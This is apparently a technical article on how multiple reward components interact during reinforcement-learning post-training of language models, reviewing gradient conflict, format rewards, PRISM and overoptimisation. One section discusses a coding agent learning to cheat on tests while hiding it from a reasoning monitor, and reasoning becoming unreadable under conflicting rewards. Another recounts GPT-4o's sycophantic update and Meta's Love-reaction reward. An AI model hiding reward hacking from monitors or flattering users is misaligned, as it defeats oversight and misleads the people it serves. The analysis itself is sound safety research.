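Pi = softplus(−kp × Δi)

where softplus(x) = log(1 + e^x), a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative x and close to x for large positive x. The constants ks, kp and λ set how strongly each signal counts, and ε prevents division by zero. The three factors are larger for components that lag behind the others, vary a lot, or have stopped improving. AMRP multiplies them and rescales the products so that the weights average 1.

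Suppose that at step 40 format and length each average 0.94, all three scores are 0 or 1, and the means are steady. With the settings from the mathematics experiment, AMRP would give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the other two about 0.06 each. A correct answer in the wrong format would then earn about 2.87, and a wrong answer that satisfied format and length would earn about 0.13. The running averages would delay this shift in weights.

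When accuracy falls this far behind, AMRP comes close to training on correctness alone. A correctness-only run might therefore have matched AMRP's accuracy, which makes the missing baseline more important. This emphasis on correctness also helps explain why AMRP's format score was 70%, compared with 94% for equal weights. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to harder problems, on which long responses run out of tokens before closing the required tags. On AIME, the hardest set, only 43% of AMRP's responses had the right format.

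AMRP's average accuracy was between 54.5% and 60.7% in all the settings that Yuan and colleagues tried, at least 17 points above the equal-weight run. Its advantage over the untrained model is much less certain, because that model scored 55.9% and two of the settings scored lower. The default settings gave the highest average in every comparison.

The test of AMRP's separate signals suggests that differences of a few points may be noise. The progress factor P can hardly affect the weights, because each new batch counts for only a tenth of the running average. A jump of 0.2 in a component's batch score would change P by about 7%. Yet removing P lowered average accuracy from 60.7% to 57.1%, mostly because of a nine-point fall on AIME, or fewer than three of its 30 problems. The model attempted each problem 32 times, but it always chose the most likely next token, so the repetitions add little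 information. The main results come from single training runs.

Equal weights were far less harmful when the components improved together. In another experiment, one reward model scored helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and the three scores were highly correlated. Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with AMRP. When the rewards were correctness and citation quality, equal weights again improved one at the expense of the other. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, the same model's citation score rose from 39.0 to 44.6, but its correctness score fell from 22.2 to 18.0.

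### Small changes and different endpoints

Xu gives a larger example of how sensitive the final policy can be. He trained a 72-billion-parameter text-and-image model on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each class. In one comparison, he made a slight change to the safety reward model and left everything else the same. In another, he removed about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Each change produced large shifts on safety and human-values benchmarks.

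Xu interprets these shifts as evidence for the policy jumps in his theory. They could also come from path dependence, in which an early difference changes the rollouts used in all later updates, or from ordinary variation between runs. Xu says a second training framework gave comparable final performance, which is some reassurance, but he does not report how much results vary when the same setup is run repeatedly.

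A team can look for crowding out in its logs by counting how many responses have each combination of component scores. Component averages are not enough, because if half of the responses are correct and half are well formatted, anywhere from none to half of them may be both. If none are, the policy has no example of the response the team wants.

### When format makes correctness learnable

Another component can also supply the rollouts that a correctness reward needs. A program must find an answer before it can check it. Verma recommends a strict parser that reads only an answer inside a box and counts anything else as unparseable, because a parser that guesses may reward the wrong number. The drawback is that a correct answer outside the box gets no reward.

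Suppose a model solves 40% of problems but puts its answer in the box only 1% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The correctness verifier rewards 0.4% of rollouts, and only 3% of groups of eight contain a rewarded rollout. A short trial of the correctness reward alone would probably show no improvement. If format training raises the boxing rate to 95% without changing the model's mathematical ability, the same verifier rewards 38% of rollouts, and 98% of groups contain both successes and failures.

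The order of training matters. Training on format first and correctness second could work well, while a short correctness stage followed by a format stage might teach the model only the format.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, provide evidence from models that learn to answer questions with a search engine. If the model does not put a query between the right tags, no search takes place. They compared a reward for the final answer alone with one that also covered format. They define the second reward case by case, but it is equivalent to a plain weighted sum:

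(1 − λ) × correctness + λ × format

with λ between 0.2 and 0.4. There is no gate in this formula, yet format can still determine whether the model has any search results to learn from.

The comparison covered three model sizes and two algorithms, GRPO and PPO. *Base* models have learned only to predict text, and *instruct* models have also learned to follow instructions.

| Model | Base, GRPO | Base, PPO | Instruct, GRPO | Instruct, PPO |
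|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 → 38.2 | 30.3 → 38.9 | 33.6 → 31.9 | 32.5 → 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.0 → 42.0 | 43.1 → 43.4 | 39.6 → 37.8 | 38.5 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.2 → 49.1 | 47.9 → 45.9 | 44.6 → 47.1 | 43.3 → 45.6 |

Each cell shows the percentage of exactly correct answers without and with the format reward. The format reward improved performance in only 8 of the 12 comparisons, although Jin and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The average gain was 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruct models. We would expect this if the reward mainly helps models that cannot yet call the search engine reliably.

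For the 3B base model under GRPO, the format reward added about 11 points on questions that require several pieces of information and less than 2 on simpler ones. This difference also fits, since a model that can't search reliably should lose the most on questions that need several searches.

Jin and colleagues also tried an extra reward for useful search results when the final answer was wrong, but it lowered the average score in three of four comparisons. The format reward was already in place, and the correctness reward may have been enough to teach the models what to search for.

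### A reward that looks harmful alone

None of those comparisons trained on format alone, so they cannot show how the rewards interact. In *MCP Bridge*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) ran all four combinations. They trained two small models to call software tools, using one reward for choosing the right tool and another for writing the call in a valid format. They tested the models with F1, which here measures the overlap between the tools the model called and the tools the task required.

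Qwen3-4B scored 62.7% before GRPO training. After training, it scored 60.7% with the selection reward alone, 63.1% with the format reward alone and 67.4% with both. The selection reward therefore lowered the score by 2.0 points on its own but raised it by 4.3 points when added to the format reward, an interaction of 6.3 points.

Ahmadi and colleagues repeated the comparison with three variants of GRPO and a larger model. The table shows how much the selection reward contributed in each case, calculated from their scores.

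| Model and algorithm | Selection reward alone | Added to format reward | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | −2.0 | +4.3 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Dr. GRPO | −5.1 | +2.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, BNPO | −5.1 | −3.9 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | −1.4 | −1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | −5.1 | −1.7 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, Dr. GRPO | −3.0 | +2.5 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, BNPO | −3.7 | +0.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | −3.6 | +0.4 | 4.0 |

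The selection reward lowered the score in all eight cases when used alone, but raised it in five when added to the format reward. A team that had tested it only by itself would have had good reason to drop it, which would have been a mistake in several cases.

The test had 300 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals extend about five points either side of each score, so most of them overlap. All eight interactions are positive, but they are not independent, because they share the same test tasks and only two untrained baselines.

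The cause is also less clear than in the boxed-answer example. The untrained 4B model produced no recognisable tool call in 22% of tasks, so the format reward could have helped there. But the selection reward already penalised missing calls, and its parser accepted several layouts. The format reward may have made selection easier to learn in some other way.

### Checking the starting policy

*Agent World Model* tested a recipe for training tool-using agents with and without its format reward. Without the reward, more than 20% of actions still had format errors after 50 steps, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With it, errors quickly fell to a low level, and the average rollout took about 27% less time.

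The correctness reward cannot score a response that is cut off before its answer, even if the format is correct. In Verma's first attempt at an arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every rollout this way. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of rollouts were too long, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

Rewarding format for wrong answers has the opposite risk, as the run by Yuan and colleagues showed. Giving the format reward only for correct answers removes that risk, but a model that almost never uses the box will then almost never receive the reward, because a strict verifier cannot recognise correct answers that are not boxed.

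Before testing a correctness reward alone, a team should sample from the starting policy and measure what share of responses finish and what share the verifier can parse. If either share is close to zero, a flat result is weak evidence about the effect of the correctness reward.

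## Checking what the components share: network weights, and parts of one response

Reward components that never score the same prompt, like R1's helpfulness and safety rewards, can still interact because a language model uses the same network weights for every prompt. Training it to refuse a dangerous request can also make it refuse a harmless one.

### How a step for one component changes another

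Write Ji for the policy's average score on component i. Its *gradient*, gi, is a list with one number for each network weight, giving the rate at which Ji rises as that weight increases. A small step of size s along gi changes component j's average score by approximately

s × (gi · gj)

The *inner product* gi · gj multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A step for component i raises component j's score if the inner product is positive and lowers it if the inner product is negative. Researchers call the negative case *gradient conflict*. The inner product equals the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Most papers report only the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and leaves out the lengths.

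A toy model with three weights, a, b and c, shows how this works. The log-odds of refusing a dangerous request are a + c, and the log-odds of refusing a harmless question are b + c, so the two prompts share c. A safety reward pays 1 for refusing the dangerous request, and a helpfulness reward pays 1 for answering the harmless question. If the model refuses the dangerous request with probability p and the harmless question with probability q, the inner product of the two gradients is

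−p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

With both probabilities at 50%, this is −0.0625. A safety step of size 1 raises refusals of the dangerous request from 50% to 62%, and refusals of the harmless question from 50% to 56%. Helpfulness falls by about 6 points, even though the safety reward never scored the harmless question.

If the model refuses the harmless question only 1% of the time, the inner product is −0.0025, and the same safety step does almost no damage. But if that rate rises to 10% during training, the inner product becomes nine times as large. The cosine stays at −0.5, so a team that tracked only the cosine would miss the change.

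The inner product changes during real training for similar reasons. Each gradient is an average over responses from the current policy, and the effect of one network weight on those responses depends on the values of the others. Every update, including one for a third component, therefore changes both gradients. The formula also assumes a step along the gradient, but optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each weight.

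### Rewards for different prompts

In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths prompts with a correctness reward and on chat prompts with a reward model. The maths and chat gradients often conflicted in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen-2.5-7B scored lower on maths after mixed training than after training on maths alone, even when 90% of the mixed prompts were maths.

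Cai and colleagues then removed the opposing part of each gradient when two gradients conflicted within one module of the network. This raised the average score across maths, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen, compared with ordinary mixed training. These gains are better evidence than the cosines that conflict does harm, although removing part of a gradient also changes the size of the update.

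The order of training mattered too. Training Qwen on maths before chat lowered its chat score by 9.6 points compared with chat training alone. Training it on chat before maths lowered its maths score by only 1.3 points compared with maths training alone. Cai and colleagues found that maths training had made the model's outputs less varied, so chat training started with a narrower range of responses. Some of the interaction may therefore come from the choice of rollouts, as in the previous section, rather than from opposing gradients.

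Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, found much less interference between reasoning tasks. They trained separate copies of a model on maths, science, logic and code, then added all four sets of weight changes to the original model. The combined model kept about 95% of the single-task models' accuracy.

This percentage makes the combined changes look better than they are because it includes accuracy that the model had before training. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, single-task training raised accuracy by an average of 9.3 points, and the combined changes raised it by 6.6 points, or 71% as much. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 6.5 and 3.3 points, so the combined changes gained about half as much.

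Zhu and colleagues also removed each task's change from the smaller combined model. The table compares, in percentage points, the resulting drop with the gain from training on that task alone.

| Task | Gain from its own training alone | Loss when its change is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Science | 16.9 | 10.5 |
| Logic | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Code | 6.6 | 5.3 |

For every task, the single-task run correctly showed the direction of the task's contribution to the combined model but overstated its size. Removing a task's change moved the other tasks' average accuracy by only −0.1 to +0.9 points. Because each copy trained separately, these results isolate the effect of sharing network weights and exclude any effect that one reward has on the responses available to another.

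Zhu and colleagues explain why the tasks can coexist by the directions of the weight changes, which had an average cosine of about 0.00001. Two random directions in a space of 1.5 billion weights typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so the changes were about as unrelated as random ones. Yet training on maths alone raised science accuracy from 34.9% to 42.5%, more than half of the gain from training on science. Training on one task can evidently affect accuracy on another even when the weight changes are nearly perpendicular.

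The two studies may disagree because they combined different tasks. Zhu and colleagues used four reasoning tasks, and training on one usually helped the others, while Cai and colleagues combined maths with open-ended chat. But reasoning tasks can also conflict. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compares six reasoning domains and finds nearly all cosines within 0.15 of zero. Maths and code have negative cosines with almost every other domain, and the most negative is between maths and code.

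Such cosines may not reliably predict which rewards will interfere. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *One Step, One Lead*. The gradients of two domains had a positive cosine in 9 of their 16 replicates, but the next update still caused substantial damage in some of those 9. Two measures based on gradients at a single point correlated only weakly with the damage (−0.19 and −0.22).

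Lin and colleagues did better with a measure of how far each update raises the probabilities of words that the previous update lowered. Its correlation with later damage was 0.40, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.69, so it may not be a reliable warning either.

### Rewards for the same response

In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the gradients from a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward that scored the same responses. They trained Qwen3-4B for 100 steps, once by adding the two gradients and once with their own method, ORPG. When the cosine between the gradients is positive, ORPG reduces the influence of the longer one. When the cosine is negative, ORPG removes the opposing parts. The table gives the average cosine in each third of training.

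| Method | Steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 | Conflicts in steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0% |
| ORPG | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 19% |

The rewards were the same in both runs, so the training method changed how they interacted. The two rewards helped each other at the start, so a measurement taken only then would not have shown the later conflicts. The training prompts were general instructions from the Alpaca dataset, on which a helpful answer is probably rarely harmful, so the cosines might be lower on dangerous requests.

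ORPG, the run with more conflict, produced the better policy. Averaged over three test sets, it scored 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, against 5.19 and 6.70 for the plain sum. The policy may have first learned what both rewards favoured, leaving mostly the choices on which they differed, so a falling cosine may be a sign of progress.

Most of ORPG's gain came from balancing the gradient lengths. Removing that step lowered helpfulness by 0.38 and harmlessness by 0.19, while removing the step that handles conflicts lowered them by only 0.03 and 0.04. Fang and colleagues averaged three training runs for each version, and these differences are large compared with the variation between runs for the full method. In a second experiment, with rewards for correct and short maths answers, the full method reached 66.7% accuracy and the plain sum of gradients reached 66.0%, so balancing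 the lengths does not always matter much.

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found a similar imbalance between tasks. Some tasks produced much larger gradients, which gave them more influence on joint training, but they did not necessarily improve more. Two components whose gradients have a cosine of zero can still compete if the optimiser limits the total size of each update, because a larger gradient for one reduces the other's share of the update.

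### Rewards for different parts of one response

A reward may score only part of a response, such as R1's final summary. Under ordinary GRPO, a score for the summary also trains the reasoning, because every token in the response gets the same advantage. Some methods apply each reward only to the part it scores. The parts still share network weights, and the answer still depends on the reasoning before it.

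Kaufmann and colleagues proposed a way to predict one consequence of this in March 2026. They consider a reward with two terms, one for the written reasoning and one for the final output. The behaviour they measure is *monitorability*, meaning how well a reader of the reasoning can tell what the model is doing. They assume that the reasoning starts out transparent, and they sort pairs of terms into three classes:

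- The terms are *in conflict* if text that scores well on the reasoning term cannot describe the computation needed for a good output. Monitorability should fall.
- They are *orthogonal* if some text can score well and also describe that computation accurately. Monitorability should not change.
- They are *aligned* if writing text that scores well makes the model do computation that improves the output. Monitorability should rise.

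These names refer to classes that depend on which combinations of text and computation can earn a high total reward, not on the cosine of two gradients.

Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for passing tests and a penalty if a monitor finds a plan to cheat on them in its reasoning. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the agent earns the highest total reward by cheating without mentioning it. A requirement to write the reasoning in capital letters would be orthogonal, because the agent could still describe the cheating in capitals. A reward for logically sound steps could be aligned with a reward for correct answers.

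The effect of the monitor's penalty therefore depends on the reward for passing tests. If a team trained on the penalty alone, the agent would have no reason to cheat, and reasoning that never mentions cheating could be honest. With the test reward added, the same reasoning might conceal a cheat. The penalty score would look good in both runs, so the team would also need to check the code.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the classification on two tasks. In one, a monitor looked for reasoning about inserting a backdoor into code. In the other, a model had to track a sequence of coin flips while a monitor looked for reasoning about the coins. They used both ordinary reinforcement learning and an in-context version, in which the model adapts to rewards in its prompt and its network weights don't change.

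Monitorability fell when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were orthogonal or aligned. In the coin-flip task, a length penalty that conflicted with the output reward led the model to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. These results support the predictions for conflicting and orthogonal rewards. Aligned rewards were predicted to improve monitorability, not just keep it high, but reasoning that is transparent from the start has little room to improve.

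Conflicting rewards were also much harder for models to optimise. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest this may explain why some earlier experiments put pressure on the reasoning without making it less transparent. A short or weak trial could miss the problem for the same reason.

The framework applies only when the two terms add linearly, so it does not cover a gate that rewards good reasoning only when the answer is correct. A team may also not know before training which class a pair belongs to. In the coding example, that depends on whether the agent can pass the tests honestly.

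### Training one policy for each reward

If rewards interfere because they share an update, a team could train one policy for each reward and combine the policies afterwards. PRISM, the method that Liang and colleagues proposed, starts from this idea. It uses the product form of the KL-regularised optimum to write the combined policy as

π\*(y) ∝ π1(y)^α1 × ... × πK(y)^αK / π_neg(y)^γ

Each *positive policy* πk is the optimum for component k alone. The *negative policy* π_neg is the optimum for a penalty that is large whenever a response scores badly on any component. Dividing by π_neg makes such responses less likely. The exponents αk set the influence of each reward. They must add up to 1 + γ so that the reference policy, a factor in all of these policies, counts exactly once in the result.

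With this formula, a team can change the exponents without retraining any policy. Adding a reward takes more work because the penalty behind the negative policy depends on all the rewards.

In practice, PRISM's policies share more than its formula suggests, because they all use a single network. Each policy has its own *prefix*, a short set of learned vectors that accompanies the prompt. Training a positive policy updates its prefix and the shared network, while training the negative policy updates only its prefix. The positive policies' gradients therefore update the same network weights and can still conflict. Liang and colleagues argue that PRISM reduces this conflict, but report no gradient measurements.

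The positive policies also learn from the same responses, because PRISM samples its rollouts from the combined policy. The correctness policy therefore trains on responses that the format policy helped to produce, which doesn't happen in a single-component run. When Liang and colleagues instead sampled each policy's rollouts from that policy alone, tool-use accuracy on their strict measure fell from 36.2% to 34.6%.

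### Combining policies one word at a time

The formula for π\* applies to whole responses, but a language model writes one token at a time. At each step, PRISM raises each policy's probability for the next token to the same exponent as in the formula, multiplies the results across policies, and rescales the products to add up to 1. In practice, it does this by adding weighted *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes probabilities. Liang and colleagues write that the normalisers reduce to a constant that does not depend on the token. This is true of the normalisers in the whole-response formula, but it does not make the two procedures equivalent.

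Let F(w) be the product that PRISM computes for a possible next token w. The exact combined policy would choose w with a probability proportional to

F(w) × V(w)

where V(w) sums, over every way the response could continue after w, the product of the F values of all the later tokens. V(w) is large if the policies favour the same continuations and small if they favour different ones. It depends on w, so rescaling F alone cannot replace it.

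The earlier three-response example shows how much this can matter. Suppose unsafe compliance and refusals both begin with "I", as in "I would mix" and "I can't help", while safe useful answers begin with "First". We use the reference policy as the negative policy and give it, the helpfulness policy and the safety policy an exponent of 1 each. This reproduces the plain blend of the two rewards.

| Policy | Begins with "I" | Begins with "First" |
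|---|---|---|
| Reference | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Helpfulness | 92.7% | 7.3% |
| Safety | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Exact combination | 65.5% | 34.5% |
| Combination one word at a time | 84.6% | 15.4% |

Both trained policies give "I" a high probability, but the helpfulness policy usually continues with unsafe compliance, while the safety policy usually refuses. Neither continuation scores well on both rewards. V is 0.35 for "I" and 1 for "First". Leaving V out cuts the share of safe, useful answers from 34.5% to 15.4%.

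PRISM could still work. Its training rollouts come from the word-by-word combination, so the rewards can correct some of these errors as the policies learn. But the policy it trains differs from the one in the formula, so the evidence for PRISM has to come from its experimental results.

### PRISM's results

The table gives the percentage of science questions that a model answered both correctly and in the right format. The baseline is the best of GDPO and the two GRPO runs described earlier, one using the sum of the rewards and the other their product.

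| Model | ScienceQA, baseline | ScienceQA, PRISM | GPQA, baseline | GPQA, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 58.0% | 68.5% | 9.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 76.3% | 76.5% | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 84.0% | 84.1% | 27.5% | 28.6% |

PRISM led in all six comparisons, but only the DeepSeek model improved by a wide margin on both tests. Most of its gain on GPQA came from format compliance, which rose from 27.7% under the best baseline to 81.3%. Accuracy rose only from 30.8% to 33.0%.

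The paper also reports an overall gain of 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but this figure appears to rest on an arithmetic error. PRISM's GPQA average is given as 58.45, but the three scores being averaged have a mean of 47.62. With the corrected average, the overall gain is about 2.6 points.

On tool use, PRISM reached 95.2% format compliance, compared with 93.8% for GDPO. Ignoring formatting errors, its accuracy was 53.5% to GDPO's 52.1%, but on the strict measure it was 36.2% to GDPO's 36.4%. With helpfulness and safety rewards on Alpaca prompts, PRISM scored 3.17 and 3.65, while GRPO with the summed rewards scored 3.03 and 3.49. PRISM also scored higher on both in two other test sets. Liang and colleagues did not repeat the runs, so the smaller differences may be noise, and they never used more than three rewards.

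They also changed the exponents after training on tool use with rewards for correctness, format and length. They gave one positive policy an exponent of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Each of the three measures was highest when its own policy had the largest exponent. In one example, a user asked to buy two cinema tickets. The model called the purchase tool when the correctness policy had the largest exponent, but wrote a well-formed call to look up show times when the format policy did.

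A team could use the same control to switch off a component by setting its exponent to zero and rescaling the others. This would take much less compute than a leave-one-out run, but it would not show the result of training without the component. The shared network and the negative policy would already have learned from that component's scores, and the remaining policies would have trained on rollouts that the component influenced.

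## Checking whether one imperfect component restrains another

Most reward components are imperfect measures of what a team wants. A user's thumbs-up usually marks a good answer, but some users also click it when the model flatters them. A policy trained on predicted thumbs-ups can exploit that error unless another component gives flattery a low score. The components interact here because at least one of them is wrong, whereas in the run by Yuan and colleagues, hacking occurred even though each reward was valid.

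### How one flawed score limits another

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw, and the model either flatters the user or points out the flaw. The reference policy flatters in 20% of its responses, which is odds of 1 to 4. In the idealised setting of the second section, a user-feedback reward multiplies those odds by 5, and the team's main reward, which is better at detecting bad advice, divides them by 25. These numbers are invented.

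| Trained on | Flattering responses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| User feedback | 56% |
| Main reward | 1% |
| Main reward and user feedback | 5% |
| Main reward, user feedback and two other changes of the same strength | 56% |

The feedback reward raises flattery by 36 points on its own, but by only 4 points when the main reward is present. A team that tested the feedback reward alone might reject it, even though it would do little harm in the blend and might improve other behaviours.

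The last row shows the opposite mistake. Suppose each of the team's three changes multiplies the odds of flattery by 5. Tested one at a time on top of the main reward, each raises flattery from 1% to 5%. That is about four more flattering answers in a hundred test conversations, which nobody will notice without counting. Together, the three changes multiply the odds by 125, overwhelming the main reward and raising flattery to 56%. Adding the three separate increases would have predicted 12%.

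The main reward can restrain the feedback reward only if it doesn't make the same error. If the raters who supplied the main reward's training data also liked flattery, the main reward would make the problem worse. Agreement between the two scores on ordinary responses doesn't show whether they share the error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains why a similar check on a single proxy is weak. Even if a proxy correlates well with the true reward under the reference policy, the true reward can be arbitrarily bad for behaviour the reference policy never produces, and reinforcement learning may lead the policy to that behaviour.

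Instruction following provides an example of one reward restraining another. A program can check whether a condolence note has exactly 50 words, but not whether the note is comforting. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that GRPO training on such checks can produce models that put the constraint ahead of the rest of the request. Adding the score of a general preference reward model raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, to 31.6. The resulting model followed instructions slightly less well than one trained on the checks alone, but still scored more than 5 points higher on instruction following than before training.

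*IFDECORATOR* (2025) objects that mixing the two rewards trades one ability for another and leaves the cause in place. It proposes checking whether the response fulfils the user's intent and using "trip wires" to detect hacking. The objection is only partly convincing, because a good restraint should lower the verifier score if the model earned some of it by neglecting the request. An intent check is also a second judgement of the same response, so the disagreement is mainly about which restraint to use. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that both remedies require running another model during training, which takes more memory and time.

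### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a restraint that may have failed is the ChatGPT update mentioned in the first section. OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. It was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please the user. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

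By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night, they tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published its detailed explanation on 2 May.

The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, changes to memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. It initially thought that each may have played a part in "tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together they had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

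The combined model also passed most of its tests before launch:

- *Offline evaluations*, which cover abilities such as mathematics and coding as well as personality and general usefulness, generally looked good.
- *A/B tests*, in which a small number of users tried the new model, suggested that people liked it.
- *Expert testers* gave a less favourable verdict. Some said that the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

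OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch based on the user tests, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were not fully independent of the new reward, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates among the measures it uses in such tests. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, those ratings distort the reward and also make the test results look better. A favourable A/B test was therefore weak evidence that the new reward was harmless.

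### An interaction or a missing measurement?

OpenAI's account establishes that the deployed model was too sycophantic, that the update included a new feedback reward, and that no launch evaluation measured sycophancy. It does not establish that the changes interacted, since OpenAI published no leave-one-out comparisons and its wording is tentative.

A simpler explanation fits the same facts. The feedback reward might have made the model sycophantic even if OpenAI had changed nothing else. It would still have looked beneficial when tested separately, because the test did not measure sycophancy. In that case, the team could have fixed the single-component test by adding a measure of sycophancy, without testing any combination.

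The changes to memory and data complicate matters further. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory can also add information about the user to the conversation, which can affect the model's answers even if the rewards stay the same.

Even the claim about the primary signal could mean two things. The added rewards may have shrunk the primary reward itself, either because the team rescaled the weights to a fixed total or because the algorithm divides every component by a shared standard deviation, as GRPO does. Or the primary reward may have kept its full strength while the other rewards together outweighed it, as in the invented example above. OpenAI has not published the weights or the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell which happened, if either did.

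The case is therefore good evidence that separately approved changes can together produce a bad model. The claim that the rewards were entangled is only a conjecture, though a plausible one from the people best placed to make it.

### A similar reward at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested a similar kind of reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, changing only its weight. They trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a Love reaction (a heart emoji), which only about 0.1% of responses receive.

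Han and colleagues knew that this reward sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely react warmly when a chatbot turns them down. Using a safety classifier to remove such examples from the training data helped only slightly, so they left most of the data alone and relied on a separate safety reward to control the bias.

Three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were trained with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on the Love reward was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In live tests with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of Love reactions rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3.

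Scores on the other two rewards, helpfulness and safety, both fell. Helpfulness fell further as the Love weight rose, while safety fell by a similar amount at both weights. The paper's introduction nevertheless describes the 28% gain as achieved "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Han and colleagues preferred the version with a weight of 0.1, which lost little helpfulness. They also warn that optimising too hard for Love reactions can lead a model to end its responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

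The three rewards also scored responses to different prompts. The safety reward covered prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and the Love reward covered prompts from ordinary users. If an ordinary user asked for something that the model should refuse, only the Love reward would have scored the answer. The safety reward could then restrain that answer only through its effect on the shared network weights.

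Better prediction would not have solved the problem, because a heart emoji is an imperfect sign of a good answer. A reward model that predicted the emoji perfectly would still reward responses that please users without helping them. The actual model already predicted well. Its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in users' Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which was trained directly for those reactions.

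Because only one weight changed in this experiment, we can attribute its results to the feedback reward much more confidently than we can from OpenAI's account. But every run included helpfulness and safety at the same weights, so we still don't know how much they restrained the Love reward, or how much worse it would have been without them.

### The point at which more reward starts to hurt

Training on a flawed score can improve the true objective at first and then make it worse, even as the score keeps rising. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this pattern, which researchers call *overoptimisation*. When several flawed scores are blended, the point at which each one becomes harmful may differ from where it was when that score was used alone.

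Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* as the first study of this question, as far as they know. They trained GPT-2, a small and already old model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference reply. The other depended on whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information.

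The researchers first trained on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and tracked the quality of the replies. In both cases quality rose and then fell. They called the reward score at which quality peaked the *proxy point*. They then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores together. The surface peaked at a different pair of scores from the two separate proxy points.

A small calculation shows how correlation can cause this. Let s1 and s2 be the average scores on two components, both starting at 0, and suppose that quality is

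−(s1 − 1)² − (s2 − 1)²

which is highest when both scores equal 1. Training on the first component also changes the second if the two are correlated. By the covariance formula in the second section, s2 changes by c = Cov(r1, r2)/Var(r1) for each unit of s1. If c stays constant, a single-component run follows the line s2 = c × s1, and quality along that line peaks at

s1 = (1 + c)/(1 + c²)

With c = 0, the peak is at 1, the right value. With c = 0.5, it is at 1.2, because training on the first component past 1 still raises the second, which is too low. A blend that trains both components directly can raise the second without extra training on the first, so a target of 1.2 overshoots. With c = −0.5, the peak is at 0.4, because training on the first component lowers the second. A team that stopped there would give up most of the first component's benefit.

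Moskovitz and colleagues tested the joint proxy points with a method that adjusts the weights during training to hold each score at a target. The joint points worked better as targets than the points found separately, and better than targets 10% higher or lower. This supports the claim that proxy points found one at a time can be wrong for a blend.

The evidence that correlation is the cause is weaker, since the researchers did not vary the correlation. They also used only one dataset and two rewards, and they measured quality by averaging other automatic metrics instead of using human ratings. They predicted the joint optimum from the fitted surface, and no single-reward run had reached it.

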